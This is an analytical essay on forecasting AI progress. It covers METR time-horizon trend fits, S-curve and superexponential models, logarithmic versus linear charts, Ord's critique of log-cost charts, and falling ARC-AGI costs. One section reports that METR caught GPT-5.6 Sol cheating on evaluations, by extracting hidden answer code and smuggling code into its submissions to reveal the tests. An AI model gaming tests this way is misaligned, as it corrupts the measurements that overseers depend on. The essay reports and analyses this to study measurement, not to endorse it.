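The last column uses a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. The result hardly changes because three other models also affect the slope, which makes a fit much safer than a comparison of two points. But the models at either end of the window affect the slope most, so a fit still depends on where it starts. Adding GPT-4 at the beginning lengthens the doubling time from 120 days to 151.

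### Seven months, four months or three

METR's own fits use more models and show the same dependence. In the table below, the yearly growth is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days on the enlarged task set.

| Start of window | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged tasks | Growth per year, enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
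| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

At these three growth rates, a horizon that starts at Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would reach 19, 37 or 93 hours a year later. After five years, it would have grown about 600-fold at the slowest rate and 1.6 million-fold at the fastest. None of the benchmark changes that Ho and colleagues tried had nearly as large an effect.

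The 2019 figure for the enlarged tasks combines old and new estimates, because METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on those tasks and reused their old estimates. This partly explains why the two figures in that row are so close. The best horizons barely changed between March 2023 and May 2024. The 2024 figure is steep because its window leaves out most of that flat stretch, which a window starting in 2023 includes.

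There is a reasonable case for starting in 2024. The Epoch index changed pace that April, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September, so a forecaster who expects reasoning models to keep setting the pace has a reason independent of METR's data to ignore earlier years. But the shorter window contains fewer models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in its fit from 2023 and no interval for its fit from 2024. METR first noticed a possible speed-up in its original paper, when only six data points supported it, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The post's tenfold growth a year implies a doubling time of 110 days, which lies between METR's fits from 2023 and 2024.

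Kwa used another window in his January list of limitations for METR (2026), reporting that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

The recent windows have done better than the seven-month trend at forecasting a few months ahead, which is why Schrittwieser's first prediction came true early. Nobody knows whether a fast or slow period comes next, so the long window has an advantage for forecasts of several years because it includes both.

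### Which models count

An odd choice of models can be harmless. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that societies should stop pursuing economic growth before they build very powerful AI. To show how fast AI is improving, they took 32 models from METR's data but fitted their trend only to the 10 with "gpt" in the name.

This rule left out every Claude model, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which don't have "gpt" in their names. It kept gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI gives away. The resulting set is a poor representation of both the frontier and OpenAI's best work. Yet the fitted doubling time, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, was about 7 months, and the same team's fit to all 32 models gave 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8. The selection was careless, but it wasn't cherry-picking,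 because a fairer choice gives almost the same result. The results are close partly because both sets cover the same long period, from GPT-2 in 2019 to November 2025.

The same team made a more important selection in a chart that compares the doubling times of 12 AI measures with Moore's law. They started with 298 measures and kept those that were growing, that an exponential fitted reasonably well, and that had a fairly narrow interval. This removed 140 measures and left 158. They also dropped Epoch AI data that Epoch had not rated "confident", then picked 12 measures they considered representative. They disclosed the rule in the caption, which describes the measures as ones that "exhibit exponential growth". But a chart limited to measures that grow exponentially can't be evidence that AI in general grows exponentially.

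They also write that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year", but METR's data show only that the tasks are getting about three times as long. Nguyen and Fithian's results undermine the step from length to capability, because multiplying task length by a given factor is not equally hard at every length.

METR's choice of models matters too, because nearly everyone uses its data. METR warns on its tracker that the tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR has limited staff and publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it. That rule is sensible, but METR is now least able to measure the strongest models, so the missing points are probably not a random sample.

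### Corrections to the newest points

METR sometimes revises the plotted points as well. Until 3 March 2026, its curve-fitting included a penalty that made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail, so its horizon, the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent, lies near the end of the data. A shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, which makes the horizon look longer. For weak models, the mistake tended to have the opposite effect. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed earlier ones less.

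A correction of that size has little effect on a long trend but can greatly change a short one. If it had lowered only Claude Opus 4.5's estimate, by the full 20 per cent, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would have lengthened from 151 days to 159, but the doubling time from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would have gone from 188 days to 422. The real change was smaller, because GPT-5's estimate probably fell too.

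In the note that explained the mistake, METR also tested other reasonable ways of analysing Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time. The last column below gives the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. Sonnet's horizon is kept at 60 minutes because most of these changes have little effect on older models.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
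|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected figure | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | 109 days |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

In the second row, the model's horizon gets shorter even though it has been given a better record. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures on them make the whole curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and falls to 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

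The adjustment for task lengths addresses a different bias. METR estimates that four in five individual human attempts take within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that its staff's estimates are usually within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. Only the strongest models' horizons depend much on these tasks. METR considers its adjustment very uncertain.

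The private-only figure excludes the tasks METR has published, about 15 per cent of the total. On a few of these, all long research-engineering tasks, success rates rose from between 0 and 50 per cent with Opus 4.5 to between 86 and 100 per cent with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects the private-only figure is lower mostly because of how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

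All of these changes lower the newest point on the chart, so METR's headline figure for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be too high than too low for this kind of task. Even the lowest figure implies faster growth than the 196-day trend since 2019. There is therefore still evidence of a speed-up, but it may be much smaller than the fit from 2024 suggests.

### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

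Changing the curve can have a larger effect than changing the dates. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-curve:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how steep the curve is and δ₂ sets when it rises. The fitted inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had fitted an S-curve to earlier data and reported an inflection point far in the future.

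METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in minutes. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. A curve that puts GPT-4 at twice its measured horizon misses by 5.4 minutes, for a squared error of 29. A curve that puts Codex-Max 10 per cent too high misses by 17 minutes, for a squared error of about 300. When errors are measured in minutes, the small relative error on the new model therefore counts ten times as much as the large one on the old model. When they are measured in logarithms, the error on GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much as the one on Codex-Max.

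The fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on models from late 2024 onwards. Someone who cares only about the hours of work AI can do might accept that, but METR's choice is better for estimating a trend, because minimising errors in minutes gives the most weight to the models whose horizons are least certain in minutes. METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. Its intervals for GPT-4 and Codex-Max both run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, which for Codex-Max means from 81 to 411 minutes.

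The S-curve seems to fit the data well. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR's line was never meant to minimise errors in minutes. Their curve also has an extra parameter, which makes a close fit easier. The interval for a single model can be more than five hours wide, so a curve that misses by only 5 minutes is fitting noise.

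Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling, γ, in minutes, but it can be estimated from the curve's inflection point on 6 June 2025. The bracketed part of the formula is zero there, and σ(0) is one half, so the horizon is half of γ. Two of the 15 models came out on either side of that date, o3 in April with a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 in August with 138. If the curve passes near both, its horizon at the inflection point is between those values, and its ceiling is between 188 and 276 minutes. A straight line between the two models gives a horizon of 114 minutes in June and a ceiling of 228 minutes, a little under four hours.

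Later models have gone well past that. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Those figures come from the enlarged task set, on which o3 and GPT-5 also scored higher, at 121 and 214 minutes. Repeating the calculation with these values raises the ceiling to about five and a half hours, or seven at most. Opus 4.6 alone might not rule out a ceiling this low, because the lowest figure in the table above is 5 hours 20 minutes, but Mythos makes such a ceiling very hard to defend.

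On 19 December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks, slightly above the top of the range for the ceiling. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, but the last model it includes is Codex-Max, which came out five days before Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 alone couldn't have refuted the curve, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The curve was fitted in minutes, though, so a point that high would have pulled strongly on it and probably moved the inflection point later.

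Ge and colleagues call continuing exponential growth plausible, say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast, and describe their goal as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are. In the abstract, though, they go further and argue that the data do "not support exponential growth", even over shorter periods. Their point about fragility is well supported, and two S-curve fits with inflection points years apart are a good example of the instability that made METR reject such curves. But the claim in the abstract fails, because an exponential described the data at least as well once each model's error counted in proportion to its size.

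They also propose why growth might slow. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on the quality of its basic training multiplied by the benefit of reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. When basic training levels off, reasoning is still improving quickly, so the product keeps rising and can look like a single exponential. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one component after another levels off, and finally stops growing. A further breakthrough would add another S-curve and keep the horizon growing.

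This fits the history. Marcus was half right in 2024, because bigger models were bringing smaller gains, but reasoning models then took over. However, the second model puts the inflection point for reasoning on 6 June 2026, a year later than the simple S-curve does. Its forecast also stays close to METR's original trend, in which horizons double every seven months, until July 2026. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of four to five hours in May 2026, when METR put Mythos at 16 hours or more. So far, the second model has been too low for the same reason as METR's original trend. Whether a plateau follows depends on future breakthroughs, which no fit to past horizons can predict.

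### A curve that reaches infinity

Forecasters can make the opposite mistake with a curve that bends upwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues backed *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do a researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. Part of the model extended METR's 80 per cent horizon, giving roughly equal weight to an ordinary exponential and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

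With the forecasters' central settings, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings on the faster curve is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. The table compares this curve with an exponential that keeps doubling every 4.5 months.

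| Months after the start | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 20 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 | 25 hours | 344 hours |
| 40 | 119 hours | about 240 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived at month 10, counting from April 2025. Its 80 per cent horizon was about 70 minutes in METR's March figures, which fits both curves well, and METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect a difference of eight minutes. A chart that ended there could show either curve fitting the latest point, even though one would reach six working weeks by month 45 and the other would have no limit.

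The best-known criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. The curve reaches infinity before 2030, so putting that date into its formula produces a complex number, −2542 − 11372i. The date when it reaches infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start, so even a system with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. The forecasters treated the 10 per cent figure as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

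The infinite point doesn't by itself invalidate the model, because a formula can be a useful approximation for a few years and absurd afterwards, and the model switched to another method once the horizon reached the forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder. It matters more whether there was good evidence for this curve. The forecasters cited METR's faster doubling time for 2024 and 2025, but titotal objected that a recent speed-up could equally be the start of a faster exponential, or a temporary burst. Data from such a short period can't distinguish between these possibilities.

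The forecasters also expected the curve to steepen because companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training. GPT-4 was reportedly released seven months after its training ended, and Grok 3 about one month after. But titotal pointed out that, on a chart of release dates, a shrinking delay makes past growth look faster than it was. If the delay fell from seven months for GPT-4 to one for Claude Opus 4.5, plotting both models by the end of their training would put them six months further apart and raise the doubling time between them from 151 days to about 179. The adjusted figure is only a rough guide, since GPT-4 probably improved during the months before its release. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove the argument.

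titotal found that the curve in the forecasters' published graph did not match the one in their model. Readers who checked new METR results against the graph were therefore testing a curve that had not produced the forecast. Labeling the graph as only an illustration would have prevented most of the confusion.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. One bug titotal found moved their central date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. After all the fixes and improvements critics prompted, the date in Lifland's version of the horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30. Revisions of this size may be normal in a young field, as the forecasters believed, but a shift of more than two years is large for a scenario named after a single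 year.

They also defended the upward bend, and said they should have given it more weight. If AI eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and an ordinary exponential can't reach infinity in a finite time. That argument is sound if AI gets that far, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time. Kwa's example showed how sensitive a forecast can be to such a number.

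The forecasters later graded *AI 2027* against events and put actual progress at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and afterwards at about 75 per cent. A development forecast for two years after publication would take just over three years at 65 per cent, and two years and eight months at 75 per cent. The forecasters were grading their own work, and a single percentage doesn't show that some predictions did much better than others. The grades still suggest that *AI 2027* was too fast and that the simple S-curve was much too slow.

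### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

By the summer of 2026, METR could no longer give a reliable starting point for any of these curves. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or breaks a task's rules instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass.

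Sol's time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | — |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting it as success gives credit for skills the tasks weren't designed to measure. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong. The resulting interval extends beyond five working years.

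Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Depending on which of these numbers is used for Sol, a chart-maker could show that between then and the date of METR's report on Sol, the horizon stopped growing, doubled every eight weeks, or doubled about every month. METR's standard method is the best choice for comparison with earlier models because it treats them all alike, but even its result isn't enough to tell whether Sol is better or worse than Opus 4.6.

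METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That judgement is reasonable, but because it relies partly on the trend, Sol can't serve as independent evidence that the trend continued. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. METR thinks the instructions given to a model can affect how often it cheats, so wording the same tasks differently might have produced a different horizon.

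## Logarithmic and linear scales, and how readers take them

Charts of the same models, dates and horizons can look very different on linear and logarithmic scales. A linear axis is right for showing how much something has grown, and a logarithmic axis for showing how many times larger it has become, so neither is more honest than the other. Some writers treat the linear axis as the honest one because ordinary readers understand it, while others prefer a logarithmic axis because it suits exponential growth.

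### METR's horizons drawn twice

The table below shows how high METR's five horizons from January 2026 would appear on a linear and a logarithmic chart, as a share of each chart's height. The linear axis runs from 0 to 320 minutes and the logarithmic axis from 1 to 320 minutes, so the height on the logarithmic chart is ln(horizon)/ln(320).

| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
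|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1% | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 19% | 71% |
| o3 | 121 | 38% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 67% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 100% | 100% |

On the linear chart, the rise in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet fills four-fifths of the height. On the logarithmic chart it fills 29 per cent, while the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fills 49 per cent.

An employer who wants to know how much more work a model could take on needs the linear chart. On a logarithmic axis, a rise in horizon from 3.5 to 7 minutes looks the same as a rise from 160 to 320, but only the second could change anyone's working day. A forecaster who wants to know whether growth has sped up needs the logarithmic chart, because steady exponential growth on a linear axis always seems to have just started rising steeply. If a horizon doubles every four months, the latest year accounts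 for seven-eighths of a linear chart's height, whether the chart ends in 2024 or 2026.

Campaigners can use either the linear chart, where the curve rises steeply, or the logarithmic one, where progress forms a straight line that they can extend into the future, as Aschenbrenner did. Sceptics do better with the logarithmic chart, because an alarming new model often falls on the existing trend line. A company's choice depends on whether it is ahead. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and the lower-scoring GPT-5 takes up a third of the chart's height on the linear scale but only 7 per cent on the logarithmic one, so Anthropic would prefer the linear scale and OpenAI the logarithmic.

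The scale also changes how certain the numbers look. METR's interval for GPT-4's horizon, from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, covers less than 2 per cent of the linear chart's height, which makes the estimate look almost exact. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, spans more minutes than the whole axis. On the logarithmic chart, each interval covers a quarter of the height, because each upper bound is about 4.3 times the lower bound. The logarithmic chart is clearly better here, since the two estimates are about equally uncertain in proportion to their size.

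A logarithmic axis can't start at zero, so the chart-maker has to choose where it starts. Starting at one second, the length of METR's shortest original task, would place GPT-4 at 54 per cent of the axis's height and make the climb look gentle, while starting at three minutes would place it at 3 per cent and make the climb look steep. This resembles cutting the axis of a launch chart, except that a straight line stays straight. Equal steps on a logarithmic axis are also not necessarily equally hard for AI, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed.

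### Percentages and log-odds

Percentage scores raise a similar problem. On a linear scale, a rise from 50 to 55 per cent looks the same size as a rise from 90 to 95, but the first cuts errors by a tenth (from 50 in every hundred to 45) and the second halves them (from 10 to 5). The linear scale suits a customer who counts finished tasks, because either rise gives five more per hundred. Someone who has to find and repair every mistake would care much more about the second rise.

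Log-odds put the two steps on a scale that reflects this difference. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

ln(p/(1 − p))

They equal zero at 50 per cent and grow without limit as the score approaches 100. The two steps are then

50 to 55 per cent: ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.50/0.50) = 0.201 − 0 = 0.201

90 to 95 per cent: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.944 − 2.197 = 0.747

A rise from 90 to 95 per cent adds 0.747 to the log-odds, nearly four times as much as a rise from 50 to 55 per cent. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent also adds 0.747, so log-odds magnify progress near zero as well as near the ceiling. This makes them useful for tracking several generations of models on one test, provided the test has many questions and few faults.

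Faulty questions distort a linear chart only slightly but can badly distort a log-odds chart. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 4 per cent of a test's questions, and models that know the right answer get no credit for it. A model that truly solves 90 per cent will score 86.4, and a later one that solves 98 per cent will score 94.1. The errors reduce the measured gain only from 8 to 7.7 percentage points, but in log-odds they reduce it from 1.69 to 0.92, hiding almost half of the improvement. Later models will seem to stop improving at 96 per cent, however good they are.

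Small tests cause the opposite problem, because near the maximum score a log-odds chart can make one lucky answer look like a breakthrough. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 98 to 99 per cent means solving one more task, but it raises the log-odds by 0.70, almost as much as going from 90 to 95 per cent. A perfect score has no finite log-odds.

### Ord's objection to logarithmic costs

In January 2025, Toby Ord criticized what he named the "log-x chart", a graph with cost or computing power on a logarithmic horizontal axis and the score on a linear vertical axis. His essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), explains that a straight line on such a chart makes steadily shrinking returns look healthy, whereas one on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential growth look modest.

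Such a line has the formula

score = a + b × log₁₀(cost)

where b is the number of points gained each time the cost rises tenfold. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent at $1 a question and 80 per cent at $100, which makes b 30. Every further 10 points then multiplies the cost by about 2.15. The climb from 20 to 30 per cent adds $1.15 to the price of a question, while the climb from 70 to 80 adds about $54. On an ordinary cost axis, half of the improvement would come in the first tenth of the chart, and the curve would then flatten.

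Simple repetition can produce this pattern. Imagine a test with equal numbers of tasks on which a model succeeds once in 10 attempts, once in 100 and once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more group, so the score rises by about the same amount each time. Ord cites *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran models up to thousands of times on each problem, kept the best answer, and got nearly straight lines between about 20 and 80 per cent. This method works only where answers are easy to check. Ord guessed that OpenAI's reasoning models did better than simple repetition, but he pointed out that their charts couldn't show it.

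OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 made these charts popular. It showed o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition in two panels, one plotted against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other against the power used while answering. OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, Ord works out that each panel spans a roughly hundredfold increase. Over that range, more computing power while answering raised the score from about 20 per cent to 80, but more training raised it only from about 33 to 66. The two lines look like equally steady progress, but Ord estimates that getting from 20 to 80 by training alone would take a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, compared with a hundredfold increase while answering.

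There is a reasonable case for a logarithmic cost axis, because computing prices tend to fall by multiples. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed about threefold a year, and that computing power gets about 1.4 times cheaper a year. Ord combined these estimates into a fall in cost of about fourfold a year. At that rate, any tenfold price cut would take 1.7 years, whether from $1,000 to $100 or from $10 to $1, so equal distances on the axis would represent equal waits. Ord used this reasoning for the forecast he drew from OpenAI's next model.

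### The o3 chart and its changing price

That model was a preview version of o3, announced in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzles mentioned earlier, with 6 attempts at each task, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The o1 models on the same chart scored between about 8 and 32 per cent. Many people concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the benchmark in three months.

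Ord objected that the chart did not compare o3 and o1 at the same cost. Even the cheaper run of o3 used more than ten times as much computing power as o1 at its low setting, and the more expensive run used more than a thousand times as much. These gaps look small on a logarithmic axis. A puzzle cost about $3,000, a thousand times what Ord estimated an untrained person would charge. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped.

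ARC Prize later revised the cost twice. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to borrow prices from other models.

| Date of estimate | Basis | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | First estimate | about $20 a task | about $3,000 a task |
| March 2025 | Price of o1-pro | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | Price of o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

The $30,000 figure is an inference from the tenfold rise at the cheaper setting, and it reached the press through articles such as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*. In a thread that April, Ord (2025) wrote that o3 stood "barely above the o1 trend" on the revised chart, and that training on the puzzles could easily explain the remaining gap. That was a fair reading given the price he had. But a tenfold change in price moves a point by a full gridline on a logarithmic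 axis, and the latest price moves o3 most of the way back. This again supports his original view that o3 probably did improve on o1 at a given cost.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one on the chart, with less computing power to draw on. The released model scored 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 per cent at its medium one. At its high setting it answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82 per cent of those right. ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because too few answers had come back. The missing tasks tended to be harder, so the 82 per cent was probably too high.

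### How long the price took to fall

Ord reasoned that a thousandfold cost gap would take about five years to close if costs fell fourfold each year. His best guess was that AI would score above 88 per cent at human cost in under six years, and he was confident that "we're talking years". ARC Prize, which had paid people about $5 a task, expected o3's abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

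Later results on the same benchmark favour ARC Prize.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

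The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of the benchmark by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026). The Gemini 3 Pro result comes from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and the Gemini 3.1 Pro result comes from Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro aces benchmarks, I suppose*.

Claude Opus 4.6 met Ord's condition on its own, 13 months after his essay. It cost $1.88, less than the $3 he allowed for a person and the $5 ARC Prize had paid. Vahdati and colleagues use a stricter human cost of 30 to 60 cents, based on one or two minutes' work at median wages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost falls within even that range. "Under six years" was literally correct, but Ord had described the o3 result as a glimpse of what the same money would buy in 2030.

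The size of the fourfold rule's error depends on which o3 result is the starting point. The cost per task fell nearly 9,000-fold in 14 months from the run with 1,024 attempts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the rule predicts about fivefold. This exaggerates the change, because most of the starting cost came from repeated attempts. It is fairer to compare the run with 6 attempts to Gemini 3 Pro, which had almost the same score. The cost then fell 53-fold in 11 months, about 15 times the fall of less than fourfold that the rule predicts. The forum post compared Gemini 3 Pro with o3 at $200 a task, ARC Prize's price as of November 2025. At that price, the fall would have been about 400-fold.

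Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost fell 390-fold between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro, but they think this largely reflects fewer parallel attempts rather than better algorithms. Fewer attempts can't be the whole explanation. When o3-preview made fewer attempts, its score dropped by 12 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat that cheaper run by 15 points at less than half the price.

Training on similar puzzles is a more serious possibility. All these scores should come from the same 100 tasks, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet. But companies have had the public puzzles for years, and Vahdati and colleagues say they can't separate better reasoning from preparation for the test. Results on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor from March 2025, suggest that preparation for the old puzzles isn't the main cause. The released o3 scored under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. According to The Decoder, Google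 reports 77.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the two benchmarks share a format, so practice on one may help with the other.

Ord's forecast failed because he applied a rate from the history of training to the cost of answering questions, though he had warned that the two might differ. The table shows what companies charge, which may fall faster or slower than what they spend. One benchmark is not enough to replace his fourfold rule with another number, and costs may have fallen unusually fast on ARC-AGI-1 because so many teams were trying to solve it cheaply.

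His point about diminishing returns has held up better. With 1,024 attempts instead of 6, o3-preview gained 5 points for each tenfold rise in cost, compared with 30 points in the typical climb from 20 to 80 per cent. The ceiling at 100 per cent explains only part of that difference, because o3-preview's gain per tenfold rise was still only about a quarter of the typical gain when measured in log-odds. Vahdati and colleagues estimated an average gain of 15 points per tenfold rise across different systems, but they had costs for only 10 of them. A straight line on a log-x chart remains a poor reason to expect that spending more on the same model will keep raising its score.

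Ord was also right that the lines for two models need to cover some of the same costs before the models can be compared, since a higher score at a higher cost may only show what the older model would have scored with more money. He recognised improvement when a chart allowed this comparison. In the same thread where he marked down o3, he wrote that o3-mini had really broken the trend, since it used a thousandth of the computing power.

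Charts that plot scores by release date leave out cost. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model he assumes it was built from. The new model scored 34 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. He estimates that only 6 of those points would remain if its answers were as short as the old model's. The other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, at up to 30 times the price per question. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 per cent of the gain on a science test and 92 per cent on a mathematics competition. The calculation covers only one pair of models and assumes a straight line that can't hold near the ends of the scale, but it shows that most of the gain on a release-date chart can come from higher spending.

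### Experiments with readers

The best evidence on how people read logarithmic charts comes from the early months of Covid. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,074 Americans to see the country's death toll on a linear or a logarithmic axis. They asked participants whether deaths had risen more in the week before 6 April or the week after. Participants also answered a similar question about an invented infection and predicted the death toll a week ahead.

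The percentages below come from converting the study's regression coefficients, which are in log-odds.

| Result | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about Covid deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Accurate prediction for a week ahead | 41% | 30% |
| Unreasonable prediction | 53% | 64% |

People who saw the logarithmic charts did worse than chance. They were probably comparing the heights of the two rises, as they would on a linear chart. A reader who did the same with a logarithmic chart of METR's horizons would conclude that AI gained more minutes before Claude 3.7 Sonnet than after it, when the later gain was more than four times as large.

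These large differences partly reflect the questions. "In which week did deaths rise more?" is easier to answer from a linear axis, which shows absolute increases directly. A question about which week had the faster growth rate might have favoured the group with the logarithmic chart. The groups differed much less in their predictions, and the group with the logarithmic chart tended to guess too high, so the flatter line did not simply make people complacent.

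Romano and colleagues also conclude that the scale changes worry and policy preferences, but their evidence for this is weak. Without adjustment for other variables, people who saw the linear chart were only slightly more worried about the health crisis (p = 0.08), and they wanted businesses to stay closed 2.3 days longer, which could easily be chance. That difference grows to 17 days when the researchers adjust for other variables, but those variables include how well people had understood the chart, which depended partly on which chart they saw. Adjusting for something the treatment affects can create a difference between the groups even if the treatment had no effect on their preferences.

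An experiment in Canada supports the same conclusion. Its 2,500 participants saw a linear chart of COVID-19 cases, a logarithmic one or no chart. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* reports that the choice of scale did not affect support for confinement. Changing the axis can therefore badly mislead people about the numbers without changing what they want the government to do, at least on a subject they hear about every day.

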